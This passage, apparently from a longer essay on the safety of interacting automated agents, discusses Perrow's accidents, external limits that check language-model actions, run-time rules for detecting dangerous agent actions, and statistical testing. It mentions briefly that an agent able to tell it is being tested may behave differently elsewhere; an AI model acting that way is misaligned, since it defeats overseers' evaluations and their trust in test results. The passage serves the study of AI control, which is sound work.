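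Perrow's claim is hard to test, because a system without a serious accident may not have had one yet. The Berkeley findings are less encouraging for scripts than for crews. Sailors train together and can tell one another when something looks wrong, whereas the owners of two pricing scripts may never find out that their programs are interacting. An invariant can rule out an accident that somebody has thought to describe, provided the parts work as the proof assumes, but Perrow was writing mainly about accidents nobody had described, in systems where parts sometimes break.

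### Agents whose rules nobody can list

A language-model agent has no list of rules, so no one can check that each rule preserves an invariant. But the proof still works if something outside the agent enforces the limit. If a shop's website rejects every price above $200, no price on the site will exceed $200, whether a script, a learned table or a language model proposes it. The designer can assume the agent might attempt anything, and only has to check the website.

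Such a barrier has to cover every route. A proof that OpenAI's agents were isolated in July 2026 would have had to include the shared systems through which they exchanged messages. The conditional guarantees of assume-guarantee reasoning apply to language models in the same limited way. Nobody can prove that a language model will always meet a given condition, but a simple program that checks the model's actions before they take effect can guarantee that those actions meet some conditions. The method used for the building robots doesn't apply to language models, because each robot depended on all the others having followed the rules.

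Limits at run time are more flexible, but somebody has to specify what triggers them. *AIR* (2026) describes rules that detect dangerous actions by language-model agents and set out how to respond. A rule against putting a metal fork in a microwave misses other dangerous objects, while one that treats microwaves in general as a fire hazard produces more false alarms. When a language model wrote the rules, it sometimes proposed impossible remedies, such as restoring a deleted file. One rule could often cover a group of similar risks, but a different kind of risk usually needed a new rule. This approach therefore shares some of the weakness of fixing games one case at a time.

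The same statistical formula applies to testing learned agents, but its conditions are harder to meet. Updating the model restarts the count of test runs, and an agent that can tell it is being tested may behave differently elsewhere. Agents that influence one another are also not independent. If 1,200 agents share a message board and nothing goes wrong, that counts as one successful run of the group, not 1,200. After a single successful run, the failure rate could still be as high as 95 per cent by the same formula.
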